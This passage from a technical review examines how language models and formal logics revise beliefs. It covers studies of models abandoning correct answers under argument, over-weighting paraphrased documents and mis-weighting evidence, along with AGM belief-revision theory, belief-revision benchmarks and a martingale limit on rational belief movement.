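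Opposing advice may also reasonably get more weight than supporting advice, because the prompt described the adviser as a model trained on the same dataset, and the two might well make the same mistakes. Suppose both are right 80% of the time, and the adviser repeats the model's answer on half of the questions and works out its own on the rest. Its agreement is then worth only 1.5 to 1, because it may just be repetition. Its disagreement is still worth 4 to 1, because it disagrees only when it has worked out its own answer. It is therefore reasonable to give agreement somewhat less weight, but not to give disagreement extra weight. Disagreement is never worth more than 4 to 1 in this example, and Gemma gave it more than its stated value.

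### Arguments in place of a track record

Most contradictions come with reasons rather than a statement of how accurate the source is. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested how models respond to reasons alone. They first had a model write an argument of one, three, five or ten sentences for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In a fresh session, a model answered the same question. If it was right, it saw the argument, introduced only by a remark that this reasoning supported another choice, and answered again. No user sounded annoyed or claimed to know better.

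The questions covered 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to moral disputes. The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned:

| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate when told it wrote the argument itself | Change from 1 to 10 sentences (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +10.5 |
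| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | −3.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | −2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | −3.4 |

The paper calls all seven models "frontier", but several are small, and the researchers switched off reasoning modes. Models can clearly give up correct answers without social pressure. Larger Qwen models flipped less often than smaller ones, but Llama-3.3-70B flipped almost twice as often as the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

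These rates do not measure how far each model over-updated, because a fall in credence from 0.55 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.99 to 0.01 both count as one flip. A good argument can also be real evidence, if good arguments are easier to find for right options than for wrong ones. In this experiment they were easy to produce for wrong options, and GPT-5.1 refused only 0.1% of requests to write one. But the challenged model had no way to know that someone had requested the argument. Every argument supported a wrong option, so a model could have a low flip rate because it ignored arguments altogether.

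For most models, the length of the argument made little difference. A one-sentence argument flipped Llama-3.1-8B in 97.1% of cases, and ten sentences did no better, which suggests that the model responded to the existence of an objection and hardly to its content. The two smaller Qwen models flipped more often after longer arguments. The three steadiest models flipped slightly less often, but those declines were not statistically significant.

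Flip rates depended much more on which model received the argument (76.7% of the variation) than on which model wrote it (12.0%). Argument quality still mattered for some models. Choosing the most effective argument for each question from the whole pool raised Qwen3.5-9B's flip rate by 23.6 points, but raised GPT-5.1's by only 2.4, which could be chance. Flip rates also varied by subject, averaging 20.9% across models for elementary mathematics and 80.8% for moral disputes. A model can check an argument about arithmetic by redoing the calculation, so a lower rate there is desirable.

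Every model flipped more often when told that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session, by 7.1 points on average. The prompt didn't mention that the model had been instructed to write it. A model could therefore reasonably take the argument as a sign that it had previously reached a different conclusion, and lower its confidence. Still, the result fits the latitude experiments, where the model's own answer also carried extra weight, although there it made the model harder to sway.

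### Copies, order and conflict among documents

An assistant that searches the web usually receives several sources, and they often disagree. Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) collected a set of about ten retrieved paragraphs for each of 1,814 real questions and found explicit contradictions in 57.2% of the sets (*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*).

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested whether models distinguish many sources from many copies of one source. The dataset has 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents supporting one side or the other. For 200 questions, each of four models received up to ten documents that opposed its initial answer. These were either distinct documents or GPT-4o paraphrases of a single document.

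Paraphrased copies persuaded all four models more than distinct documents did, although each copy should add little or nothing to the evidence. The gap ranged from 6 to 12 points across models. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, flipped in 69.8% of cases with paraphrases and 62.9% with distinct documents. Distinct documents were more effective only when there were one or two of them. The models were given no information about where any document came from, so they may have been unable to identify the paraphrases as copies. That would justify giving the two sets equal weight, but not giving the copies more.

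Other differences between the sets may have contributed. GPT-4o might have made the argument clearer when paraphrasing it, while three quarters of the original documents were rated "weak" for evidence such as citations. The average question also has fewer than five documents on each side, but there is no such limit on paraphrases, so the comparison would favor paraphrases unless Naphade matched the numbers.

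*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) found much less effect from repetition in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model is given retrieved documents to answer from. Giving models up to five copies of a document hardly changed how often they answered correctly. Paraphrases also had little effect, apart from small gains for a 1-billion-parameter model and small losses for an 8-billion-parameter one. These results are compatible with Naphade's because Naphade measured whether documents could overturn a model's initial answer, not how often the model was correct. Repetition may matter mainly when the documents contradict the model's initial answer.

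When Llama-3.1-70B began with one document on each side, it changed its answer less often overall, and the effect of additional paraphrases shrank faster than that of additional distinct documents. Smaller models did not consistently show this pattern. Llama-3.1-70B was also 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer if the document supporting it came first, although the order of two independent documents is not evidence for either answer.

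Naphade also concludes that larger models change their beliefs less in response to documents, but the supporting numbers are hard to reconcile. The paper reports an average probability shift of 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B, while its fitted curve predicts about 0.12 for a model of that size. The same model changed 12.1% of its answers after reading all the documents, which would be surprising if its probabilities had barely moved.

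A model's own report of which source influenced its decision is not reliable. When Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its decision most, it named the right one for only 26% of questions.

### How much evidence stands behind an answer

The studies so far measure how far a belief moves, given the credence it starts from. For a yes-or-no statement and a source of known accuracy, the starting credence is enough to apply Bayes' rule. Estimating a rate is different, because the same estimate can rest on a little evidence or a lot. An observer with no initial view about a coin should give heads a probability of 0.5 after 4 heads in 8 tosses, and also after 32 heads in 64. If the next 16 tosses include 12 heads, the first estimate should rise to 0.65 and the second only to 0.55.

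An AI system faces this problem whenever it judges how reliable a source is. A website that was right in 8 of 10 checks and one that was right in 80 of 100 both seem 80% accurate, but a few new mistakes should lower the estimate for the first much more.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether language models keep track of this difference. They separate a belief's content, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that the prediction is worth. They showed models either a full sequence of tosses or a one-line summary of the counts, then added 16 new tosses to both. The weight comes from comparing how strongly the final estimate depends on the old and the new proportions of heads:

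weight = number of new tosses × (effect of old proportion ÷ effect of new proportion)

An ideal observer gives 64 old tosses a weight of 64, whether they appear as a sequence or a summary. Nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave them weights between 20 and 53 as a sequence and between 9 and 151 as a summary. In the coin example, a weight of 9 would move the estimate to about 0.65 instead of 0.55 (over-updating), while a weight of 151 would move it only to 0.52 (under-updating). The largest models' weights were no closer to 64 than those of the smallest.

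The weight depended on the wording of the question as well as the form of the evidence. When Qwen3-32B estimated the number of heads in the next hundred tosses, it gave the sequence the weight of 24 tosses and the summary the weight of 128. When it estimated the probability of heads on the next toss, the weights were 53 and 42, although a correct reasoner would answer both questions from the same belief.

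Li and colleagues propose that the models keep an answer without any count of the evidence behind it, and work out its weight each time by rereading the context. In one test, they added a pattern called a steering vector to a model's internal activity to give it the answer it would have reached from different tosses. In two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 real tosses largely erased the planted answer, while an irrelevant passage of the same length left it in place. But in Qwen3.8-27B the planted answer lasted about as well as one based on real tosses. The researchers also fixed predictions before they tested the larger models. Five of the six about what determines the weight held, as did three of the eight about the form this takes.

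Writing the counts down largely fixed the problem. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses came as a summary or a sequence, although a model that miscounted also answered from the wrong total. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the sequence. The replies do not show how much hidden calculation came first, and users cannot switch off Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning.

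These results are about coin tosses, but they matter for assistants that replace a long conversation with a summary. A summary can preserve the assistant's current answer exactly and still make that answer much easier or harder to change. No single correction would work, because the error goes in both directions.

### Over-updating and under-updating in one model

In these experiments, the same model could revise its beliefs too little under one condition and too much under another, so a single score for how readily it revises them would hide this variation. Gemma 3 12B was overconfident when it could see its own answer and underconfident when it could see only an opposing one. Qwen3-32B gave 64 tosses too little weight in one form and too much in another.

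The models responded to real differences in evidence. Gemma switched answers more often as the adviser's stated accuracy rose and as its own confidence fell, and models in general resisted bad arguments better in mathematics than in ethics. But the size of their updates also depended on things that should matter little or not at all, such as who had written an answer, how many times a document had been paraphrased, and whether tosses were listed individually or given as a total.

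Reasoning before answering may be a partial remedy. It brought the weight given to the coin tosses close to the correct value, but Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning about web documents shifted probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average. The tasks differ, since the strength of a web page can't be counted the way tosses can. The timing also differed, because Naphade asked for the reasoning after the model had given an answer, when a choice-supportive bias would make that answer hardest to change.

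## Revising beliefs that are simply accepted or rejected

Bayes' rule needs a probability for every belief, but many programs store statements without one. A railway database either lists 1932 as the year the bridge opened or it doesn't. Since the 1980s, logicians and computer scientists have developed rules for changing such all-or-nothing beliefs when new information contradicts them. Most of this work builds on a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and the theory is called AGM after their initials.

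### How AGM revision works

Suppose a system accepts three statements:

- The bridge opened in 1932.
- Hale, the engineer who designed the bridge, attended the opening.
- The bridge is steel.

It then learns that Hale died in 1930. The first two statements and the new one cannot all be true, so it must give up at least one of them, but logic alone does not determine which.

In AGM revision, the system first removes enough old beliefs to make the rest consistent with the new statement, then adds the statement. To decide what to remove, it finds the largest sets of old beliefs that are compatible with the new statement. Here, one set contains the beliefs about the date and the steel, and the other contains the beliefs about Hale's attendance and the steel. If the system ranks one set higher, it keeps that set. If it ranks them equally, it keeps only the belief about the steel, which is in both.

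Gärdenfors called the preference behind this choice epistemic entrenchment. A belief is more entrenched if it explains more or is more useful in inquiry, so a law of nature usually outranks a single fact. But Almeida and Casals (2026) point out in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory gives little guidance on how to get such a ranking from users, data or experts. They add that exact revision is computationally infeasible for large applications in the worst case.

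The theory also sets six basic conditions, or postulates, on the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists them, and four matter most here:

- Success: the system accepts the new statement.
- Consistency: the revised beliefs do not contradict each other, unless the new statement contradicts itself.
- Inclusion: the system accepts nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs and the new statement together.
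- Vacuity: if the new statement is compatible with the old beliefs, the system gives up none of them.

The other two require the system to accept whatever follows from its beliefs, and to treat logically equivalent statements alike.

The postulates are meant to ensure minimal change, meaning that a system gives up no more than it must, but they enforce this only weakly. The original theory applies to the set of everything that follows from a system's beliefs, rather than to a short list like the one above. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) describes a rule for such sets, called full-meet revision, that satisfies every postulate. When the new statement contradicts the old beliefs, this rule keeps only the new statement and its consequences. If a system using it learned when Hale died, it would give up its belief that the bridge is steel.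 Logicians have since proposed extra conditions that protect unrelated beliefs.

### Alternating reports

Success is the most controversial of the six postulates. Let p be the statement that the bridge opened in 1932, and suppose that a system receives the reports p, not-p, p, not-p. Success requires it to accept each report, and Consistency requires it to drop the opposite belief. Its belief reverses with every new report, and no choice of entrenchment can prevent this. Even after a hundred reports of p, a single report of not-p would make the system reject p. If the four reports came from independent, equally reliable sources, updating by Bayes' rule would return a credence in p to where it started.

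One can defend Success by saying that the theory applies only after the system has decided what to believe. For instance, the system could accept the statement "the encyclopedia gives 1933" without accepting 1933. Statements about what different sources say do not contradict each other, so it can accept them all. A contradiction arises only if the system also believes that every source is right, and its entrenchment ranking then determines which source it stops trusting. This is a reasonable way to use the theory, but someone else has to supply the ranking that the system uses to judge sources.

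AGM revision also fails to specify a new entrenchment ranking along with the new beliefs, so the next revision could use an unrelated one. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl addressed this in 1997 with four rules for repeated revision. Suppose every way the world might be is ranked by plausibility, and the system believes whatever is true in all the most plausible of these possible worlds. When it learns a statement, it adopts the beliefs that are true in all the most plausible worlds where that statement is true. The rules require the worlds where the statement is true to keep their order among themselves, and likewise the worlds where it is false, so revision can change only how worlds in one group rank against worlds in the other.

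The system must keep some of its earlier beliefs when it learns something new. Suppose that learning that a steelmaker built a bridge would be enough to make the system believe the bridge is steel. If it first learns that the bridge is steel and then that a steelmaker built it, it must still believe the bridge is steel.

The rules do not stop the reversals, though. One rule requires that when a later report contradicts an earlier one, the system ends with the beliefs it would have had without the earlier report. In the sequence p, not-p, p, not-p, the fourth report therefore cancels the third, leaving p, not-p, not-p. The repeated not-p adds nothing, and the first not-p cancels the initial p, so the system ends with the same beliefs it would have had after a single report of not-p.

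### Rejecting news or suspending belief

*Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) gives up the Success postulate. Its system revises beliefs in the AGM way when a new statement belongs to a set of credible statements, and otherwise changes nothing. One way to define the set is to choose some core beliefs and count a statement as credible only if it doesn't contradict them.

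In the bridge example, if p and not-p are both credible, the system still reverses its belief with every report. If only p is credible, the system never gives it up, however many sources contradict it. Credibility also depends on the statement, not its source, so the system treats 1933 the same way whether it comes from an encyclopedia or an anonymous comment. Someone could define a separate credible set for each source, but would then have to decide what goes in each.

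Garapa's *Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* adds a response between accepting and rejecting a new statement. If the statement is highly credible, the system accepts it. If it is only moderately credible, the system drops the beliefs that contradict it but does not accept the statement itself. If it is not credible, the system's beliefs stay the same. For example, a system that believes the bridge opened in 1932 and receives a moderately credible denial would end up with no belief about whether the bridge opened that year.

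This stops the oscillation. If p and not-p are both moderately credible, the first contradiction makes the system undecided, and further reports on either side leave it undecided. But even ten independent reports of not-p would leave it undecided, because moderately credible reports never add up to acceptance.

### Letting reports accumulate

To add up reports, a system has to record how firmly it holds a belief. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed a way to do this in the 1980s, and Sauerwald (2024), in *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces*, names his ranking functions as a typical choice in work on repeated revision. Each possible world gets a whole number, its rank, which measures how strongly the system disbelieves it. At least one world has rank 0. A statement's rank is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true, and its firmness is

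firmness = rank of the denial − rank of the statement

The system believes the statement if its firmness is above 0, disbelieves it if its firmness is below 0, and is undecided at 0.

In one version of the theory, the system adds a report's strength to the firmness of a statement the report supports and subtracts it from the firmness of a statement the report opposes. Suppose the system believes p with firmness 3 and receives two opposing reports, each of strength 2. The firmness falls to 1 and then to −1, so the system keeps its belief after the first report and reverses it after the second. These figures are close to the log-odds in the earlier example of a model that starts at 0.90 and receives reports from two opposing sources. In Spohn's original version, each report instead sets the firmness to a given value, so the latest report overwrites the earlier ones, as it does when Jeffrey's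 rule resets a credence.

Ranks, unlike probabilities, don't add up when a statement can be true in several ways. If ten alternative years each have a probability of 0.01, the probability that one of them is right is 0.10. If they each have a rank of 3, the statement that one of them is right also has a rank of 3, because it takes the lowest rank among them.

Improvement operators, which Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez introduced in 2008, let reports accumulate without such numbers. Each report moves the worlds where it is true up the plausibility order, even if the system does not yet believe it. In a simple version, those worlds move up one step per report, so a statement that starts three steps below its denial becomes equally plausible after three reports and becomes a belief after the fourth. In *Credibility-Limited Improvement Operators*, Booth, Fermé and colleagues add a credibility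 test. Their system accepts credible reports at once and only raises the plausibility of the rest.

The table compares these rules for a system that starts by believing p. It uses the same starting firmness, strength of reports and number of steps as the examples above.

| Rule | Reports: not-p, p, not-p, p | Reports: not-p four times |
|---|---|---|
| AGM revision | Rejects p, accepts it, rejects it, accepts it | Rejects p from the first report |
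| Credibility-limited revision, only p credible | Accepts p throughout | Accepts p throughout |
| Two-level revision, both moderately credible | Undecided from the first report | Undecided from the first report |
| Ranks that add up | Accepts p throughout | Rejects p from the second report |
| Improvement | Accepts p throughout | Undecided after the third report, rejects p after the fourth |

Only the last two rules ignore alternating reports and still respond to a run of reports on one side. However, both count copies of a report as new evidence unless something else identifies the copies. The simple improvement operator also moves a statement by the same amount whether the report comes from an encyclopedia or an anonymous comment. Ranks can reflect that difference, but someone has to choose the strength of each report, which is as hard as estimating a likelihood ratio.

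### What is gained and lost without probabilities

The AGM tradition is good at representing how beliefs depend on each other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, but Bob now expects her not to.

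Abe and Bob would have looked identical if we had listed only their credences in the two original statements. Assigning a probability to every combination of statements would distinguish them, but 20 yes-or-no statements have over a million combinations. Logicians instead record a short list of basic beliefs, called a belief base, and derive the rest from it.

A belief base also helps when a system withdraws a belief and later restores it. The original AGM theory includes a postulate called Recovery, which requires that everything lost with the belief then comes back. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If the person then finds out from a reliable source that she had a child, Recovery would bring back the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter, although the only evidence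 for them was the novel. With a belief base, the person would regain only the belief that she had a child.

AGM revision can also overturn a belief held with certainty, whereas Bayes' rule can never lower a credence of exactly 1.

Researchers in this tradition also distinguish learning about an unchanged world from learning that the world has changed. Suppose a system knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If it learns that the table holds a book, it should conclude that there is no magazine. If it learns instead that someone has just put a book there, it should not draw that conclusion, because the magazine may have been there already. Similarly, two web pages that name different directors of a museum may both have been right when they were written. A probabilistic model can also capture this distinction, but only if it represents time.

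The main limitation of AGM-like theories is that they cover only full belief, as *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) points out before adopting Bayesian reasoning as its standard. These theories can't represent a fall in credence from 0.90 to 0.69, because in them a system either accepts a statement or doesn't. Ranks restore degrees of belief, but they are not frequencies, so nobody can check whether beliefs with a firmness of 3 turn out to be true as often as they should.

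Accepting statements outright also hides how the risk of error accumulates. If a system accepts 20 independent statements that each have a 95% chance of being true, it must also accept that all 20 are true, although the chance of this is only 36%. A program that has to act on one consistent description of the world may need to accept statements this way, but it will overestimate how likely that description is to be right.

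### Benchmarks for language models

Researchers can test whether language models' answers follow these rules, even though the models don't store their beliefs as a list of accepted statements. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 30 models on an early test of this kind, a dataset called Belief-R. The dataset draws on psychological research into how people withdraw conclusions when they learn something new. In the classic task from that research, people first read that a student will be in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she does have an essay to write. They conclude that she will be in the library. If they then read that she will be there if the library is open, they have reason to withdraw the conclusion, because the library may be closed. If they instead read that she will be there if she has a textbook to read, the conclusion still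 stands.

The models generally struggled to revise their conclusions when they should have. Those that were good at revising often did worse when no revision was necessary, which suggests that some were just more likely to change their answers. These models are now more than two years old, but tests should still cover both cases.

*AGM-Bench* (2026) directly tests seven models on the AGM postulates and Darwiche and Pearl's rules, using 2,400 synthetic scenarios. All seven usually satisfied Success and Consistency, but they systematically violated Inclusion by accepting statements that did not follow from their prior beliefs and the new information. They also gave up beliefs unrelated to that information. Over successive revisions, the models kept information that an earlier step had retracted and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1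 did better than ordinary chat models on single revisions, but their performance fell faster as revisions accumulated.

A high score for Success is a good sign only if the new information deserves acceptance. The test for unrelated beliefs requires more than the basic AGM postulates, since full-meet revision satisfies them but discards unrelated beliefs. Keeping unrelated beliefs is still a sensible requirement for an assistant.

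*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses longer conversations about invented things with names such as Kitylu and Atool, so that models cannot rely on facts from training. A conversation might establish that Atools normally have some property and that Kitylu is an Atool. It then adds facts one at a time, each of which supports, defeats or is irrelevant to the conclusion that Kitylu has the property. A program computes the correct answer after each fact. The main dataset has 900 conversations with 18,390 questions, covering general rules with exceptions (default reasoning) and properties passed down through categories (inheritance).

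To measure confirmation bias, the researchers took the turns on which a model had just answered "yes". They subtracted its accuracy after defeating facts from its accuracy after supporting facts. A positive gap means that it handled supporting facts better:

| Model | Gap in default reasoning (percentage points) | Gap in inheritance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
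| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 60 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 48 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 | 18 |
| Qwen3-32B, extended thinking | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | −1 | 31 |

The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. These include Qwen3-32B's gap of under 1 point in default reasoning with extended thinking, which is too small to matter. But some gaps were large, and GPT-5.1 answered correctly after only 3.5% of defeating facts in default reasoning.

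"Confirmation bias" may be too specific a name for this. After a supporting fact, the right answer is still "yes", so a model that always repeated its last answer would have a 100-point gap without weighing any evidence. The models could also see their earlier answers, and in the latitude experiments a visible answer made models less likely to change their answers.

Some models recognized that a fact counted against a conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. In default reasoning, GPT-5-mini correctly labeled 95.4% of defeating facts as weakening the hypothesis, but gave the right answer about the hypothesis only 20.3% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. But correct labels do not necessarily show a stable understanding. Asking for the label before the answer lowered Gemma-4-31B's label accuracy from 97.0% to 26.4%, and widened Gemma-4-26B-A4B's gap between label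 and answer accuracy from about zero to 26 points.

Extended thinking reduced Qwen3-32B's gap in default reasoning from 67 points to 1. The harder default-reasoning conversations average about 62 questions each, so this is some evidence that reasoning can help over many revisions, contrary to the pattern in *AGM-Bench*. The two benchmarks tested different reasoning models on different tasks, which may explain the different results.

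Sadhu and colleagues also measured how often models changed their answers after irrelevant facts in the inheritance conversations. Llama-3.1-8B did so more than a third of the time, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so less than 1% of the time. GPT-5.1's stability looks less impressive given its failure to revise in default reasoning. Gemma-4-31B's gap in default reasoning was only 9 points, so a model can ignore irrelevant facts and still give up most conclusions that new facts defeat.

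## Why beliefs oscillate and what damps the swings

When reports alternate between a claim and its negation, a system that follows AGM revision reverses its belief each time, because the Success postulate requires it to accept the latest report. A system with graded credences doesn't have to do this, but its credences can still swing too far. Credences should move when evidence arrives, so recognizing oscillation requires a standard for how much movement is too much.

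### How much movement evidence can justify

The standard comes from the martingale property, under which a rational agent's expected future credence equals its present credence. If a model at 0.90 expected to be at 0.80 on average after its next search, it would already have a reason to lower its credence. A rational model can expect its credence to change, but the average change it expects must be zero.

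Suppose the model is 0.90 confident that the bridge opened in 1932 and is about to consult a source that is 80% accurate. It should expect a 74% chance that the source will confirm the date, which would raise its credence to 0.973, and a 26% chance that the source will deny it, which would lower its credence to 0.692. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.90, because the likely small rise balances the less likely large fall.

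Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, use this property to limit how much a rational credence moves. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence, and uncertainty as p(1−p), where p is the credence. Uncertainty is therefore 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and zero at certainty. They show that expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

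The proof takes two lines. Let p be the present credence and q the next one, so that the expected value of q is p. Then:

expected movement = E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − 2p·E[q] + p² = E[q²] − p²

expected fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = p − p² − p + E[q²] = E[q²] − p²

Summing the steps extends the result to a sequence of any length. In the example above, both sides equal 0.015. The source also improves the model's expected Brier score by this amount, from 0.090 to 0.075, because a calibrated reasoner expects a score of p(1−p).

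Uncertainty cannot fall below zero, so the expected future movement cannot exceed the current uncertainty, p(1−p). This limit is 0.09 for a credence of 0.90 and at most 0.25 for any credence, however many reports arrive.

The limit applies to the average over many cases, and a single sequence can exceed it. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in a working version of the paper, give the example of someone watching two coin tosses. Her credence that both will land heads starts at 0.25. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0, a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, a movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the limit of 0.25 × 0.75.

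Very large movement is suspicious even in a single sequence of beliefs. For a rational agent that starts at 0.5, total movement (the sum of the squared changes in belief) provably exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time, and simulations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. But a single sequence can't be rejected as irrational for moving too little. If a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, each day without one raises his chances slightly, and a rational observer can go from 0.5 to near certainty in small steps whose squares add up to almost nothing.

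A credence with the martingale property also settles down eventually, with probability 1, so rational swings cannot stay the same size forever. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) relies on this convergence in a setting with no outside evidence, where a model answers the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in the context. The paper defines the model's final belief as the limit its probabilities would approach.

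### Ten alternating reports under three rules

Suppose a model starts at 0.5 on some statement and receives ten reports that alternate between supporting and denying it. The table shows its credence under three rules:

| Report | Reset to the latest source | Bayes, accuracy fixed at 80% | Bayes, accuracy unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (supports) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2 (denies) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
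| 3 (supports) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 4 (denies) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 (supports) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 6 (denies) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 (supports) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 8 (denies) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 (supports) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 (denies) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total movement | 3.33 | 0.90 | 0.31 |

The first rule discards the old credence each time, as in the resetting version of Jeffrey's rule. Its movement of 3.33 exceeds even the cautious cutoff of 2.69.

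The second rule multiplies odds, so each denial cancels the support before it. These swings are correct if it is certain that every source is independent and 80% accurate. But such sources would produce this exact sequence only about once in 9,500 tries, so the reports are a reason to doubt the 80% figure.

The third rule accounts for that doubt by updating an estimate of the sources' accuracy along with the credence in the statement. It assumes that all the sources are equally accurate and initially treats every accuracy from 50% to 100% as equally likely, so the estimate starts at 75%. Sources that often contradict each other cannot all be reliable, so after ten alternating reports the estimate falls to 61%. Each new report then moves the credence less, even though the model has no separate rule for caution.

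The third rule still responds to agreement. If all ten reports had supported the statement, the belief would have ended at 0.9995. However, the rule assigns every source the same accuracy, so if an encyclopedia disagreed with a series of anonymous comments, the encyclopedia's estimated accuracy would wrongly fall too.

### Forgetting the earlier evidence

Resetting is the extreme case of recency, in which recent evidence counts for more than equally good older evidence. A milder version raises the prior odds to a power below 1 before multiplying by the likelihood ratio:

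posterior odds = (prior odds)ᵃ × likelihood ratio

With a power of 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with a power of 0 the prior has no effect, so only the latest report counts.

Even mild forgetting can cause large swings. Augenblick and Rabin simulated an agent that starts at 0.5, receives 20 reports that are each 75% accurate, and then learns the truth. With a power of 0.95, its belief moved 14% more than its fall in uncertainty justified. The excess was 66% with a power of 0.85 and 144% with 0.75. It keeps growing as more reports arrive, because an agent that forgets never becomes certain enough for its movements to shrink.

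Calibration does not detect this error. Someone who always resets to the latest report from an 80% accurate source will be right about 80% of the time when stating 0.8, which is perfect calibration. The error shows up in the Brier score, which stays at 0.16 however many reports arrive, while a Bayesian's expected score falls towards zero.

The obvious remedy is to keep a record of the evidence. If a system stores each report with its source and likelihood ratio, it can recognize reports it has already counted and recompute its credence from the whole list instead of adjusting the last number it produced. Writing down the totals had a similar benefit in the coin-toss experiments, where models that did so gave old tosses close to their proper weight.

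### Excess movement in language models

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured movement in five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose experiments in batches, for example which ingredients to combine in a chemical reaction, and saw the results before choosing the next batch. Another model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they gave to each ingredient being in the best combination.

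All five models shifted their beliefs more than their falling uncertainty justified, whether the prompt named real chemicals or disguised the task completely. They shifted most after the first batch of results, which suggests that these results largely replaced their prior beliefs. *Martingale Score* found entrenchment instead, but in tasks where the models kept reasoning without new experimental data.

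Measurement noise can make a rational agent appear to oscillate. If a rater's estimates of a model's credence have independent errors, those errors add twice their variance to the measured movement at each step. With a standard deviation of 0.1, they add 0.02 per step, or 0.2 over ten steps, which is most of the 0.25 that evidence could justify on average. This matters for language models because their stated probabilities vary between runs on the same evidence.

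Akke and colleagues therefore estimated the noise and subtracted it. To check the method, they simulated a perfectly rational agent and added noise at the level they had estimated for the language models. The correction reduced the agent's measured excess movement from 0.024 per step to almost exactly zero, whereas the language models still showed excess movement after the correction.

That excess could still mean either that the models overreacted to the data or that they reacted correctly after starting out too confident. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in statements that are true only 70% of the time. Good evidence will on average pull its credence down towards 0.7, so its movements become predictable even if it handles each result correctly. Since most of the movement came at the first step, overconfident priors could account for part of the excess.

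People also revise their beliefs too much. Augenblick and Rabin analyzed repeated probability estimates from over three thousand forecasters on nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the estimates moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. They calculated that measurement error would have to be implausibly large to explain this.

### Fixed steps and shrinking steps

A system that tracks a quantity, such as how often a website is right, can oscillate because of the size of its steps. A common method is the delta rule, which moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome:

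new estimate = old estimate + step size × (outcome − old estimate)

Each outcome is 1 if the website was right and 0 if it was wrong. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* points out that updating the estimate with a fixed step size amounts to taking a weighted average in which recent outcomes count for more. With a step size of 0.2, the latest outcome has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.128. Because older outcomes keep losing weight, the estimate never settles, no matter how many outcomes the system observes. For a website that is always 80% accurate, the estimate keeps varying with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

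A plain average removes this variation because its step size shrinks, reaching 1/n at the nth outcome. An estimate of 0.80 based on 10 checks falls to 0.73 after one more mistake, but one based on 100 checks falls only to 0.79. The delta rule would lower both to 0.64.

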